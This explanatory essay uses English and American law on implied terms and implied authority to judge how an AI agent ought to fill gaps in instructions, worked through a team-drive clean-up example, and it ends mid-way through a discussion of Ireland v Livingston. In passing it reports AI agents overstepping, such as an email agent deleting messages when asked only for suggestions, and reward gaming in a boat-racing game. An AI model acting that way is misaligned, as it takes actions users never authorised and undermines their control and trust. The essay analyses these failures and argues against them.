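# Implied terms and implied authority as standards for AI agents acting on incomplete instructions

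## Why instructions are always incomplete, and why lawyers' answers are relevant

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions, whereas a chatbot only returns text. An agent might edit files, send messages, book travel or make purchases, often in many steps that no person approves individually. Lawyers and economists call the person on whose behalf an agent acts its principal. For an AI agent, the principal is usually the user who typed the instruction.

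Ordinary software limits people through permissions, so an account either can or cannot delete a folder. An AI agent's permissions also settle what it is able to do, but what it may do depends on an instruction in everyday language, which is imprecise. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who asks an AI agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. She has lost nothing important, but the paper still counts this as a failure because she asked only for suggestions. This is overstepping, which means taking an action outside the task and powers that the principal gave, whether or not harm follows. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites two earlier sets of tests in which AI agents that write software often went beyond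 vague instructions.

In the email case, the wording at least marks the limit. Often it does not, and the instruction has a gap, a situation it does not address. Long before computers, judges had to decide what a contract required on a point the parties never discussed, and whether someone acting for another person had the power to do something nobody had mentioned. The tests they developed are candidate standards for AI agents.

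### The team-drive example

A user tells an AI agent, "Free up 50 GB on the team drive before Friday's release." The agent has full access to the drive and to an account for buying storage. It finds 40 GB of build files, which programming tools generate when they assemble software. The tools can regenerate these files at any time, so the only loss from deleting them is a little computing time. That leaves 10 GB to find. Deleting a colleague's 60 GB video archive on the same drive would free more than enough space. The agent could instead buy extra storage for 20 dollars a month. The user said nothing about the archive, the colleague or money.

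In one version of the example, the user is at her desk and can answer a question within minutes. In the other, nobody can reach her before Friday, and the release will fail unless the AI agent finds the last 10 GB without her.

A literal reading favours the more drastic option, deleting the archive. That alone would be enough to pass 50 GB without touching any build files, whereas buying storage makes room but, strictly, frees nothing. However, deleting the archive may lose the videos for good for the colleague, who had no part in the instruction, while buying storage would charge the user or her employer 20 dollars for something they can cancel next month. The agent could also stop at 40 GB and report the shortfall, which is sensible if the user is there to read the report but would ruin the release if she is not.

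### Where the comparison with contracts comes from

The comparison between incomplete contracts and incomplete goals for AI goes back to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), a paper by a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics. The paper starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to every action in every situation. But designers write it with particular situations in mind, and the system then meets others. In a boat-racing game, for example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points, expecting it to race. The system learned to score highly by circling around the targets that gave points, and it never finished the course.

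Economists see the same problem in hiring. Ideally, an employer would use a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would perfectly align the agent's incentives with the principal's aims, but nobody can write one. Even an agreement that looks complete has gaps. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday and I will pay you 200 dollars" has a price, a quantity and a date, but neither side means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

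Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reasons contracts are incomplete with the reasons reward functions go wrong. The first two columns below paraphrase their comparison, and the third applies each reason to the team drive.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions go wrong | The team-drive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every contingency | Designers do not foresee side effects | The user never thought of the colleague's archive |
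| Thinking and drafting cost effort | Engineering and design cost effort | A list of every folder that is safe to delete would take longer than the clean-up |
| The parties cannot describe a condition clearly, or a court cannot verify it | No known technique can teach the system the right reward | "Delete nothing that anyone will miss" is a clear wish, but the files alone do not show who will miss them |
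| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | The user expects to answer questions as they come up |
| The parties leave disputes to a third party, such as a court | Designers leave completion to a third party | The user relies on the drive's administrator to settle quarrels over old files |
| One side keeps quiet for strategic reasons | Designers hide information from the system on purpose; a future system might hide information to protect its reward | The user leaves out her budget so that the AI agent does not treat it as money to spend |

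The first three rows describe limits. The next two describe choices, which are perhaps more important for short instructions. Someone who expects to know more later may sensibly leave a point open now, so a brief instruction is not a sign of carelessness. The last row applies least well to AI, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede, because machines and their designers do not bargain over rewards. They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for it as contract drafters do. They argue this from theory and parallels, without an experiment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) is a condensed version under the same title.

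### The robot, the boxes and the vase

Their main example adapts one that Amodei and colleagues posed in 2016. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box it delivers. It is then put to work in a real room, where a vase of water stands on the path it learned. The reward function doesn't penalize breaking vases, so the robot keeps to its path and knocks the vase over.

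A human worker whose contract mirrored the robot's reward function, paying her per box and not mentioning vases, would still walk around the vase. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, this is because her contract also contains an implied term that penalizes breaking it. She might have to pay for the vase, lose her job, get a bad name among employers, or feel ashamed. Law and culture supply that term, and both sides know in advance that they will. The employer can leave vases out of the contract because he can count on her to work out what to do about them. She can sign it because she can count on the same process to exclude unreasonable duties, such as finishing the job after he has locked her out of the building.

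Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that adding all the missing norms to the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract, and they vary the example to show why. Perhaps the worker has a deadline that she cannot meet without knocking over the vase. Perhaps the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, and nobody cares about vases. Or perhaps the vase is sacred, and the patients themselves believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Each change alters the answer or at least makes it less certain. The worker can predict which actions her community will punish, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need a similar ability.

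*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2026) tested one part of that ability in language models. A small model joined a debate over hard exam questions with two other models that already followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". The other two answered it only with "No response" until it complied. Joining the debate improved the newcomer's accuracy, so it stood to gain from learning the rule. With only a memory of past rounds, it mostly failed to do so, and a far stronger model in the same set-up was also largely incapable of it. Adding a component for working out the rule helped, though unevenly. Even then, the systems copied the other models' meaningless habits along with the real rule, and continued to do so when explicitly penalized for it.

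The researchers chose rules that training data would not contain, so the experiment is a fair test of learning an unfamiliar community's norms from its sanctions. It is a poor guide to the team drive, because a language model's training text is full of evidence that people mind when someone deletes their videos. In this respect a present-day AI agent is somewhere between the robot and the worker. It has a great deal of general knowledge it can use to fill gaps in its instructions, and the open question is which test it should apply to that knowledge.

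In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, with a co-author, extended the argument to the instructions that users give AI agents. They discuss a challenge from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, to turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail website within a few months. An AI agent that attempted this would have to choose products, prices, suppliers and perhaps employees, and each choice involves laws and customs that the instruction leaves out and that no user could list in full. The essay adds that these laws and norms are also incomplete. Because they are general, they leave ambiguities and conflicts in particular cases, which societies maintain courts to resolve.

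So an AI agent cannot simply look up the missing term. The company may have no rule about old videos, and a statute is unlikely to help. Lawyers' answers are relevant more for their method than for any particular ruling, because courts have had to explain how they reach a decision when the text does not cover the case, and to defend that explanation against objections.

### Contract and mandate

The worker with the boxes has a contract, while the AI agent on the team drive has something closer to a mandate, and the difference affects how to fill a gap. In a contract, two sides with their own interests exchange promises, so a court that fills a gap must choose a term both could have accepted. A mandate is the task and powers that a principal gives to someone who acts for her, and it serves her purposes. A removal firm may, within limits, read a gap in its contract to its own advantage, but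 an assistant may not do the same with a gap in her employer's instructions.

The law of agency governs mandates. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential statement of the American rules, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". The legal scholar Deborah DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that agency generally needs no contract. The principal can issue new instructions halfway through and can end the agent's authority, even where doing so breaches a contract between them. The agent must interpret its instructions in light of its fiduciary duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit.

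DeMott also points out that economists use "agent" far more widely, for almost anyone whose conduct affects another person's interests. In law, an agent represents the principal, so the agent's acts can bind her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the economists' sense, so they count a worker paid by the box as an agent.

Their own account gives a reason to prefer the mandate as a model for AI. They observe that the relation between an AI system and its designer is cooperative in principle, since the designer sets the goal and the two share it. A bargain needs a second side with something to gain, and on that description there is no such side. But they add that once the stated reward departs from what the human wants, the system and the human are in effect playing against each other.

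Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, nevertheless kept the contract as their model. They treat a user's prompt as an implicit offer, which the language model implicitly accepts or rejects. They warn against taking this too literally, because an agreement between two well-defined parties leaves out everyone else the outcome affects, such as the colleague with the videos. A mandate leaves him out just as easily. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an article on language models and contractual gaps, predicts that courts will instinctively turn to agency law. Lawyers dispute whether software can be a legal agent, but even if it cannot, agency law may offer a useful test of good conduct.

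### Three uses of a legal standard

A legal test can serve as a rule for an AI agent's decisions only if it relies on what the agent can know when deciding. The American definition of actual authority meets this condition because an agent has authority if, when acting, it reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed that she wants it to act that way.

Evaluators can also use the same test to judge the AI agent afterwards. For each of their tasks, for example, Zhang and colleagues write down the instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions fall outside it, then check the full record of the run against that list. An AI agent can complete the task and still fail the check. Evaluators may also have information that the AI agent lacked, such as the user's account of what she meant.

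The test can also be used to decide who pays, though the law often uses other tests for that. Suppose a human employee deleted the archive to make room for the release, and the videos were the colleague's own property. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, which excludes only an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer. The employer could well owe the colleague compensation even though nobody authorised the deletion. Similarly, a seller of storage can hold a principal to a purchase she privately forbade if her own conduct gave the seller reason to believe that the agent had authority.

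The three uses can give different results in a single case. Suppose the colleague had named his folder "old, can go" but forgotten that he still needed half of it. Deleting it on Thursday might be a reasonable decision but a mistake judged by what everyone wanted, and somebody would have to bear the loss. The doctrines in the following sections matter here mainly for the first two uses, deciding and judging.

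## Add only what is necessary or obvious: terms implied in fact

When a contract leaves a point open, English judges start from the position that it stays open, and whoever suffers from the gap bears the loss. They make two exceptions. They imply some terms into every contract of a certain class unless the parties exclude them, and a later section covers these default rules. They imply other terms, called terms implied in fact, into a single contract because of its wording, commercial common sense and the facts both sides knew when they made it.

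Judges imply a term in fact only if the contract needs it to work or the term is so obvious that nobody would bother to write it down. An AI agent could apply the same test to anything it adds to an instruction.

### The ship on the river bed and the officious bystander

The test of need comes from *The Moorcock* (1889). The owners of the ship *Moorcock* arranged to unload it at a jetty on the Thames, where it would have to rest on the river bed at low tide. The bed damaged the ship. LawTeacher's *The Moorcock* (2018), a summary for students, notes that the contract had no term about the state of the bed and that the jetty's owners did not control the bed. The judges nevertheless implied a term that the jetty's owners would take reasonable care to find out whether the bed would damage the ship.

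Lord Justice Bowen explained that the law adds such a term to give a transaction the "business efficacy" that both sides must have intended, meaning that the deal has to work as a piece of business. Lord Esher, who heard the case with him, looked for the "least onerous" term that would achieve this, so the jetty's owners had to check the berth but did not have to guarantee that it was safe. In *Sembcorp Marine Ltd v PPL Holdings Pte Ltd and another* (2013), the Singapore Court of Appeal asked why judges should stop at the minimum when the parties would presumably have wanted the most effective deal they could get. It answered that a judge who aimed higher would be rewriting the bargain according to her own sense of what is fair.

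The obviousness test is best known from *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939). Shirlaw had a ten-year contract as managing director of a foundry company. Another company then took control, changed the foundry's articles (its internal rules) so that it could dismiss directors, and removed him from the board. Only a director could be managing director, so he lost his job years early. His contract did not expressly promise to keep him on the board, but the Court of Appeal implied that promise, and he won damages.

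Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an "officious bystander" who interrupts the negotiations to suggest writing a term into the contract. Under this test, a judge may imply the term only if both sides would "testily suppress him with a common 'Oh, of course!'" Lord Neuberger counted this among the classic statements of the law in *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company (Jersey)* (2015), the leading modern case, decided by the UK Supreme Court. He warned that anyone using the test must phrase the bystander's question with great care, because the phrasing can decide the answer.

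Judges disagree about how the two tests relate. Lord Neuberger accepted that a term could pass on either ground alone, though he suspected this would rarely happen. The Singapore judges used the tests for different purposes. Business efficacy shows that something is missing, but several different terms might each make the contract work. The bystander test then identifies which of them, if any, the parties would have taken for granted. That division is useful for AI agents, because noticing that an instruction cannot succeed as it stands is much easier than knowing what the user would want done about it.

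### Five conditions

In *BP Refinery v Hastings* (1977), a dispute between an oil refinery and an Australian shire, Lord Simon gathered the earlier cases into a list. He was speaking for a majority of the Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries. An implied term, he held, must

1. be reasonable and equitable;
2. be necessary to give the contract business efficacy, so that no judge implies it if the contract is effective without it;
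3. be so obvious that it goes without saying;
4. be capable of clear expression;
5. not contradict any express term.

Lord Neuberger's comments on this list in 2015 explain how judges now use it. He doubted that the first condition adds anything, since a term that meets the others is unlikely to be unreasonable. The necessity need not be absolute, because it involves a value judgment about business efficacy. He thought it might help to ask, as Lord Sumption suggested, whether the contract would "lack commercial or practical coherence" without the term. Judges consider the answer that reasonable people in the parties' position would have given when the contract was made, rather than the answer of the actual parties. A judge may not imply a term into a detailed commercial contract merely because it seems fair, or because the parties would have agreed to it if somebody had suggested it.

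A court does not imply a term merely because both sides would have agreed to it. This seems perverse, but people agree to many things in negotiation that their contract does not need, often in return for something else. A judge who adds the term afterwards cannot know what the parties would have asked for in exchange.

### A rent refund that was fair but not necessary

The dispute between Marks and Spencer and its landlord shows that a proposed term can have much in its favour and still not be implied. The retailer rented several floors of a London building until 2018 and paid its rent quarterly in advance. It could leave each floor on 24 January 2012 if it owed no rent on that date and paid a further 919,800 pounds plus tax. Shortly before 25 December 2011, it paid about 309,000 pounds in rent on one floor for the full quarter up to 24 March. It paid the exit sum in January, left on the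 24th, and then asked the landlord to return the rent for the two months after it had gone, around 200,000 pounds.

Lord Neuberger thought the argument for a refund was powerful. Rent is the price of using the premises, so the landlord seemed to be keeping a windfall. If Marks and Spencer had paid the exit sum before 25 December, everyone would have known by then that the lease was ending, and it would have owed only part of the quarter's rent. Whether it owed the full quarter's rent therefore depended on the date of an unrelated payment, which he accepted was capricious.

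All five judges still refused to imply the term. Experienced solicitors had negotiated the lease, which ran to some 70 pages, and the parties had already agreed several payments connected with the right to leave, including 150,000 pounds from the landlord if the tenant stayed. More important, English law had long treated rent paid in advance as non-refundable when a lease ends early. The parties had drafted the lease against that background, and Lord Neuberger would have needed a very clear case to suppose that they meant the opposite without writing it down. The lease also worked without the term, although the outcome was odd.

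Settled practice can matter to an AI agent much as background law does in this reasoning. A team that shares a drive, for example, may have a settled practice that nobody removes another person's files. A user on that team can give brief instructions because she takes the practice for granted, and an AI agent that knows of it would need clear words before concluding that she meant to depart from it.

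### Is adding a term just careful reading?

Marks and Spencer's lawyers looked for an easier test in the Privy Council's *Attorney General of Belize & Ors v Belize Telecom Ltd & Anor* (2009). A telephone company's articles allowed only a shareholder with a particular combination of shares to appoint and remove certain directors. One shareholder appointed directors and then lost some of those shares. Nobody then had the required combination, so on the wording alone no one could remove the directors. The Privy Council implied a term requiring them to leave office.

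Lord Hoffmann explained the result by asking only what a reasonable reader who knew the background would understand the whole document to mean. In his view, an implied term only spells out what the document already means. He treated Lord Simon's five conditions as different ways in which judges have tried to express this idea, rather than as separate tests.

Some lawyers took this to mean that a reasonable term was now enough. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading and held that necessity had remained the test. The judges disagreed about the rest of Lord Hoffmann's approach. Lord Neuberger, with two colleagues, held that reading the words and adding to them are separate processes with different rules, and that a judge must normally finish the first before starting the second. He described Lord Hoffmann's remarks as "a characteristically inspired discussion rather than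 authoritative guidance". Lord Carnwath agreed about the rent but would have kept the *Belize* judgment as an authority. He thought judges sensibly go back and forth between reading and adding, since both aim to discover what the parties agreed.

Academic lawyers are divided in the same way. Carter (2013), in *Commentary on 'The Challenge of Principled Gap-filling'*, objected that Lord Hoffmann's method is circular, because a judge first reads the contract and finds a gap, then reads it again in the same way and finds none. Carter also objected that the method makes earlier cases irrelevant, since the meaning of one contract is no precedent for another. *Belize it or not*, a comment on the 2015 decision, disagrees and calls the return to separate tests a backward step that risks incoherence.

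For a court, the difference between interpreting words and implying a term may be slight, and Lord Carnwath doubted that it had much practical significance, but it matters more for an AI agent. Context can settle whether buying storage counts as "freeing up" space, because that is a question about the user's words, but whether the agent may delete a colleague's videos is a question about something she never mentioned. An agent that treats both questions as working out what she probably meant could go from a likely reading to a drastic addition without applying a stricter test. Keeping the two steps separate makes the agent notice when it is adding to her instruction rather than interpreting it. Lord Carnwath's point still has some force, because an addition can show that the first reading was wrong, but the agent can revise its reading without relaxing the test for the addition.

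### Why the point was left open

When the words of a contract don't settle a question, a judge still has to ask how the gap arose. In a 1995 case between the electronics company Philips and the broadcaster BSkyB, Sir Thomas Bingham observed that a long and careful contract may omit a point because the parties overlooked it or deliberately decided to leave it out. They may also have suspected that they would never agree on it, and left it out hoping the problem would not come up.

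The Singapore Court of Appeal made this inquiry the first of three steps. In the case before it, two companies had each owned half of a shipyard business and had agreed on equal voting power on its board. One of them, Sembcorp, later bought more shares and reached 85 per cent, but the two never rewrote the rules about the board. Sembcorp argued for an implied term that the rules resting on equal ownership would lapse once either side held a majority. The trial judge refused, and on appeal Chief Justice Menon set out the method:

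1. Find out how the gap arose, and go on only if the parties never thought of the point.
2. Ask whether the contract needs an extra term to have business efficacy.
3. Identify a specific term to which the parties would have responded "Oh, of course!" If there is none, the gap remains, and so do its consequences.

He explained the first step by describing when a judge should go no further. If the parties considered a point but could not agree on it, an implied term would override their actual choice. If they considered it and wrongly believed that their wording already covered it, the remedy is rectification, which corrects the document to match what they had agreed.

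Instructions to AI agents have gaps for the same reasons. In the team drive example, the user probably overlooked the archive, but she may have left out money deliberately. If the agent found a message thread in which she and the colleague argued over whether to keep old videos on the drive and then dropped the subject, deleting the archive would settle the argument for them. Or suppose she wrote "delete the build files, that will give us 50 GB", but the files total only 40 GB. She has made a factual mistake, and the sensible response is to tell her rather than look for other things to delete.

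A contract can be silent on a point that nobody considered and still have no gap. *Implied Terms and Commission Agreements* describes *Barton v Morris* (2023), in which Barton had tried twice to buy a property called Nash House from a company, Foxpace, and had lost 1.2 million pounds in deposits. They then agreed that if he introduced a buyer who bought it for 6.5 million pounds, Foxpace would pay him 1.2 million. He found a willing buyer, but problems with developing the land came to light, and Foxpace sold to that buyer for 6 million. The trial judge found that the parties had not considered what should happen at a lower price.

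The Court of Appeal awarded Barton a reasonable fee for finding the buyer, but the UK Supreme Court reversed this by three to two, so he received nothing. Lady Rose, for the majority, reasoned that the parties had agreed on one event that would trigger payment, and that a fee in any other event would contradict that agreement, according to the extract in LawTeacher's *Barton & Ors v Morris & Anor*. She also found no particular fee to which the parties would clearly have agreed, in a passage that the law firm BCLP reproduces in *Briefcase 2023 Quarter 1* (2023). The two dissenting judges would have awarded a reasonable fee through a term implied by law, a default rule for contracts of that kind. The narrow vote shows how hard it can be to tell a condition for payment from a gap in the contract.

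For AI agents, the majority's approach gives a fairly firm rule about conditional permissions. "If the tests pass, publish the release" settles what to do when one minor test fails, because the user has named the event that allows publication and it has not happened. Similarly, if the user of the team drive had written "you can delete build files to make room", her failure to mention other files would look like a limit, and the AI agent would need strong evidence to treat it as an oversight it may repair.

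### The case for necessity as an AI agent's rule

The best argument for this doctrine as a standard is that it keeps what the AI agent does close to what the user wrote. Bingham described the power to imply terms as extraordinary and "potentially intrusive", because the court adds a term on a point the parties did not provide for. An AI agent has the same power each time it extends an instruction, and usually nobody checks the extension before the agent acts. Under a necessity rule, the user can predict fairly well what the agent will do, because it does what she asked, plus whatever the task requires and whatever she would have found too obvious to mention. The woman in the email example would have kept all her messages, since making a list of suggestions doesn't require deleting anything.

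Bingham's treatment of alternatives matters even more. He held that a court may imply a term to cover an event only if there was one contractual solution, or if the parties would "without doubt" have preferred one of several. Showing that they would have wanted to provide for the event is not enough. An AI agent that followed this rule would stop whenever two or more reasonable options remained and the user's preference was unclear. Those are the cases in which its choice is most likely to replace a decision the user would have wanted to make herself.

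This restraint also suits language models, which readily produce plausible missing terms. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman report that models predict hidden clauses in real contracts with high success, but they limit their conclusion to contracts where the parties did not deliberately disagree. Lord Neuberger held that a plausible guess about what people would have written is not enough to imply a term.

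A further advantage is that other people can check the reasoning. Lord Simon's fourth condition requires that the term can be expressed clearly. Before acting, an AI agent could write the term it proposes to add in one sentence, such as "you also meant that I may delete other people's files". Many bad additions would then be obvious to the agent or to anyone reading its log.

### The last 10 GB

The AI agent can delete the 40 GB of build files on the team drive, because freeing space means removing something and these files are the obvious candidates. That still leaves it 10 GB short, and it cannot carry out the instruction without a further term. The table applies Lord Simon's conditions to the two terms that would let it free the rest.

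| Condition | "You may delete the colleague's archive" | "You may buy storage for 20 dollars a month" |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable and equitable | No. The colleague may lose his videos for good and had no say | Probably, since the sum is small and the user can cancel |
| Necessary | Something is, but this is not the only way | Something is, but this is not the only way |
| Obvious | No | Debatable, and it depends on how one puts the question |
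| Capable of clear expression | Yes | Yes, though it needs a spending limit that nobody set |
| Consistent with the instruction | Yes, on a literal reading | Debatable, because she asked for space to be freed |

The archive clearly fails the test. Buying storage comes much closer, but the answer depends on how the officious bystander phrases the question. Most users would probably say "of course" to "May it spend 20 dollars that you can cancel next month, if the release will otherwise fail?", but many would not if asked "May it spend your money without checking with you?" Both phrasings are honest, which is why Lord Neuberger's warning about the question matters here. The user might also prefer another solution, such as asking the colleague to move his videos, compressing some files, or postponing part of the release.

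Applied strictly, then, the test excludes both terms. The AI agent deletes the build files, stops at 40 GB and reports the shortfall along with the options. If the user is at her desk, she loses a few minutes, and this is very likely what she would want. If nobody can reach her before Friday, the gap remains and the release fails over 10 GB and 20 dollars. It is reasonable to conclude that in this second case she would undoubtedly prefer the purchase, but that conclusion relies on weighing small losses against large ones on her behalf, and judges developed the necessity test largely to keep themselves from doing that for the parties.

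### Is the test too narrow for someone with a job to do?

A failed release is a serious consequence of restraint, and it suggests that the doctrine comes from the wrong kind of relationship. A judge has good reason not to improve a lease for either company, but a principal delegates a task partly to avoid deciding every detail. Someone who asks for a flight to Rome on Monday has left open the airline, the hour and the seat. Several choices would be acceptable for each, so an AI agent that never chose between workable options could not book the flight.

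Part of this objection depends on too strict a reading of the test. Lord Neuberger's necessity is relative to the purpose of the transaction, and the purpose of asking for a flight is to have a ticket. The necessary term is a power to choose among ordinary flights, because nothing else would make sense of the request. A term can be the only solution and still leave its holder a choice of means. In *The Moorcock*, the judges required the jetty's owners to take reasonable care but did not prescribe how they should inspect the river bed.

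Judges have also allowed for informality. Carter notes that the High Court of Australia declined to apply the five conditions where the parties had plainly not tried to spell out all their terms, although he wonders whether the looser criteria differ much in practice. The Singapore judges suggested that business efficacy may be the wrong test for non-commercial agreements, such as those between family members. A one-line instruction is much more like these agreements than like a 70-page lease, so an omission from it is weaker evidence that the user left something out on purpose.

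These replies work for the flight, where the options differ little and any of them serves the request, but not for the release. Spending money, deleting files and doing nothing differ in kind, so a general power to choose the means would itself be the large addition that the test is meant to prevent. The doctrine of implied authority, which lawyers designed for people acting on someone else's behalf, gives more room here.

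### Is necessity only visible afterwards?

Another worry is hindsight. Bingham observed that disputes over implied terms almost always reach a court after something has gone wrong, when the judge already knows what happened. He called it "tempting, but wrong" to design a term that fits those events.

AI agents and the people who judge them are both tempted to decide too quickly that a step is necessary or obvious. An AI agent that has freed 40 GB but still needs more space before a deadline can see almost any step that closes the shortfall as necessary. An evaluator judges the agent's choice after learning how it turned out. If the release failed, it seems obvious that the agent should have bought the storage. If the agent bought the storage and the user was already planning to move to another provider, it seems equally obvious that it should have waited.

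The legal answer is to judge from the date of the contract. Lord Neuberger insisted that the question is what reasonable people would have taken for granted at that time. In the team drive example, the AI agent has to imagine someone asking the user, as she types her instruction, "What if the build files only come to 40 GB?" The agent can include new facts in that question, but not the pressure of the deadline or the eventual outcome. Evaluators can avoid hindsight more simply by deciding which additions an instruction supports before they see any run, much as Zhang and colleagues do for their tasks.

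This reply works better for evaluators than for AI agents, because an evaluator can be ignorant of the outcome, while an agent that has already met the obstacle can only pretend to be. A fixed date also suits a mandate less well than a contract, because the principal may have sent a message on Wednesday that changes what she took for granted on Monday. An AI agent should treat such a message as a new instruction and ask the question again as of that date. It should not treat its own difficulty in finishing the task as evidence of what she meant.

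## Do what the instructions and their purpose reasonably convey: implied authority

Under section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)*, an agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want when deciding how to act. This is a later point in time than the one contract law uses to determine implied terms. Messages the user sends after the original instructions, and obstacles the agent discovers during the task, can therefore affect what the agent is authorized to do.

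The test also covers acts that aren't strictly necessary. An agent may do what the principal asked and whatever a sensible person would take the request to include, even if there was another way to do the job. Lawyers call what the principal spelled out express authority and the rest implied authority. Both are forms of actual authority, so an agent who stays within either has done only what the principal permitted.

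### The parts of section 2.02

Under subsection 1, an agent may take action "designated or implied in the principal's manifestations" and perform "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys her wishes.

Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a chapter of a free online textbook, gives two examples of implied authority. If Paul asks Adam to auction his hand-painted figurines, Adam may accept bids even though Paul never mentioned bids. An agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf.

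Because section 2.02 covers "incidental" acts, an agent can make choices that Bingham denied to judges. The driver needs fuel, but not from any particular filling station, so he can pick one. In the same way, an AI agent booking a flight to Rome can pick a seat.

Subsections 2 and 3 explain when an agent's understanding is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs. For example, if a user has told her AI agent that by "clean up" she means moving files to cheaper storage, the agent may not delete anything when she next asks for a clean-up, even if most people would mean deletion. If the agent knows of no special meaning, it should read her words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the facts it has notice of and its duty of loyalty to her. Its understanding of her objectives must fit what she conveyed and what a reasonable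 person would infer from the circumstances in which she appointed it.

Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* illustrates these limits with two examples. In the first, the owner of a bike shop asks his assistant for a cup of coffee, and the assistant charges a 12,000-dollar espresso machine to the owner's account so that he will always have good coffee. That is probably unauthorised, because it is an unreasonable response to a five-dollar request. In the second, the owner has asked for nothing, but the assistant reads in a trade magazine that bike shop owners typically want their assistants to fetch coffee, and buys him a cup on his account. This is probably unauthorised too, even though the purchase is small and the owner might be pleased, because the assistant's belief came from the magazine and authority has to come from something the principal said or did.

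The magazine example matters for AI agents because a language model's training, like a stack of trade magazines, often lets it tell what people in the user's situation want. Under section 2.02, the model may use that knowledge to understand what this user conveyed, but the knowledge doesn't give it authority she didn't convey.

Under section 2.02, an agent may take account of an obstacle it has met, since this can change which acts are necessary or incidental. The objective is still the principal's, so the later date leaves limited room for the hindsight that worried Bingham. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes the agent as an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries, such as many trustees, are substitutes who decide for themselves what would be best for the person they serve. An agent must interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes.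 An AI agent that thinks of a better plan than its user's can therefore suggest it to her, but lacks authority to carry it out.

### Acts with serious consequences

In a comment on section 2.02, the Institute adds that an agent should consider what an act will do to the principal, even if her instructions leave room for discretion. Three kinds of act should make a reasonable agent doubt that she meant to authorise them:

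- crimes and torts, a tort being a wrong for which the victim can sue;
- acts that bring the principal no prospect of economic benefit, such as giving her property away;
- lawful acts with legal consequences that are significant and separate from the transaction she authorised, such as giving a lender a claim over her property.

The casebook chapter has an example of the last kind. Paul now wants first-edition gaming books, and Adam may sign a purchase agreement for them. But the seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from junior high school, who slips in a clause that would send any claim over the old bullying to arbitration instead of court. Adam has no authority to agree to that, and Paul is not bound. The chapter compares this to a 2018 case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, in which a lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission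 form. The court held that the lawyer lacked authority to sign it.

An AI agent that shops online will face this problem constantly, because almost every purchase requires accepting the seller's terms. Under the Institute's approach, authority to buy would normally include authority to accept ordinary terms about the purchase, but not a clause that waives the user's rights on an unrelated matter.

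Authority therefore narrows as the stakes rise, even if the principal doesn't list the dangerous acts. One weakness of the comment for AI agents is that it concentrates on consequences for the principal. Its list covers harm to a third party that amounts to a crime or a tort, but not an act that is merely inconsiderate towards a colleague.

### Authority that comes with a job

English judges infer implied authority in a similar way, though they often start from the agent's position. In the leading case, *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1968), Brayhead's chairman, Richards, signed letters committing the company to protect a business associate against losses. The board had never given him power to do so, and Brayhead tried to escape the commitment.

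In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning explained that a board that appoints a managing director impliedly authorises him to do everything within the usual scope of that office. Nobody had formally appointed Richards managing director, and being chairman did not give him that authority. But he had been acting as chief executive, often agreeing contracts and telling the board only afterwards, and the other directors had acquiesced. From this the court inferred that he had actual authority, so Brayhead was bound.

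Lord Denning also described a managing director whose board forbids him to order more than 500 pounds' worth of goods without its approval. He has no actual authority to place a larger order, but a supplier who doesn't know about the limit can still hold the company to one because he has apparent authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the third party's, and that in both cases the belief must trace back to the principal. An AI agent deciding what to do should consider only its actual authority. If a shop accepts its order, the user may have to pay, but the shop's willingness to accept doesn't give the agent a reason to place the order.

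*Hely-Hutchinson* suggests how a user could widen an AI agent's authority without writing anything down. If the agent has twice bought extra storage, reported each purchase and heard no objection, it has some reason to think she would accept a third. This inference depends on her knowing about the purchases, because otherwise an agent could widen its own authority by repeatedly exceeding it. Richards's fellow directors knew what he was doing, but a user who never opens the agent's activity log has not acquiesced in the actions it records.

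### What an ambiguous order permits

Sometimes the instruction does address the point, but in words with two possible meanings. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the classic case, *Ireland v Livingston*, in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to a firm in Mauritius for 500 tons of sugar within a price limit. He added that 50 tons more or less would not matter if that helped the firm find a suitable ship. The firm shipped about 400 tons. Livingston refused the sugar, arguing that he had ordered a single cargo of roughly the full amount.

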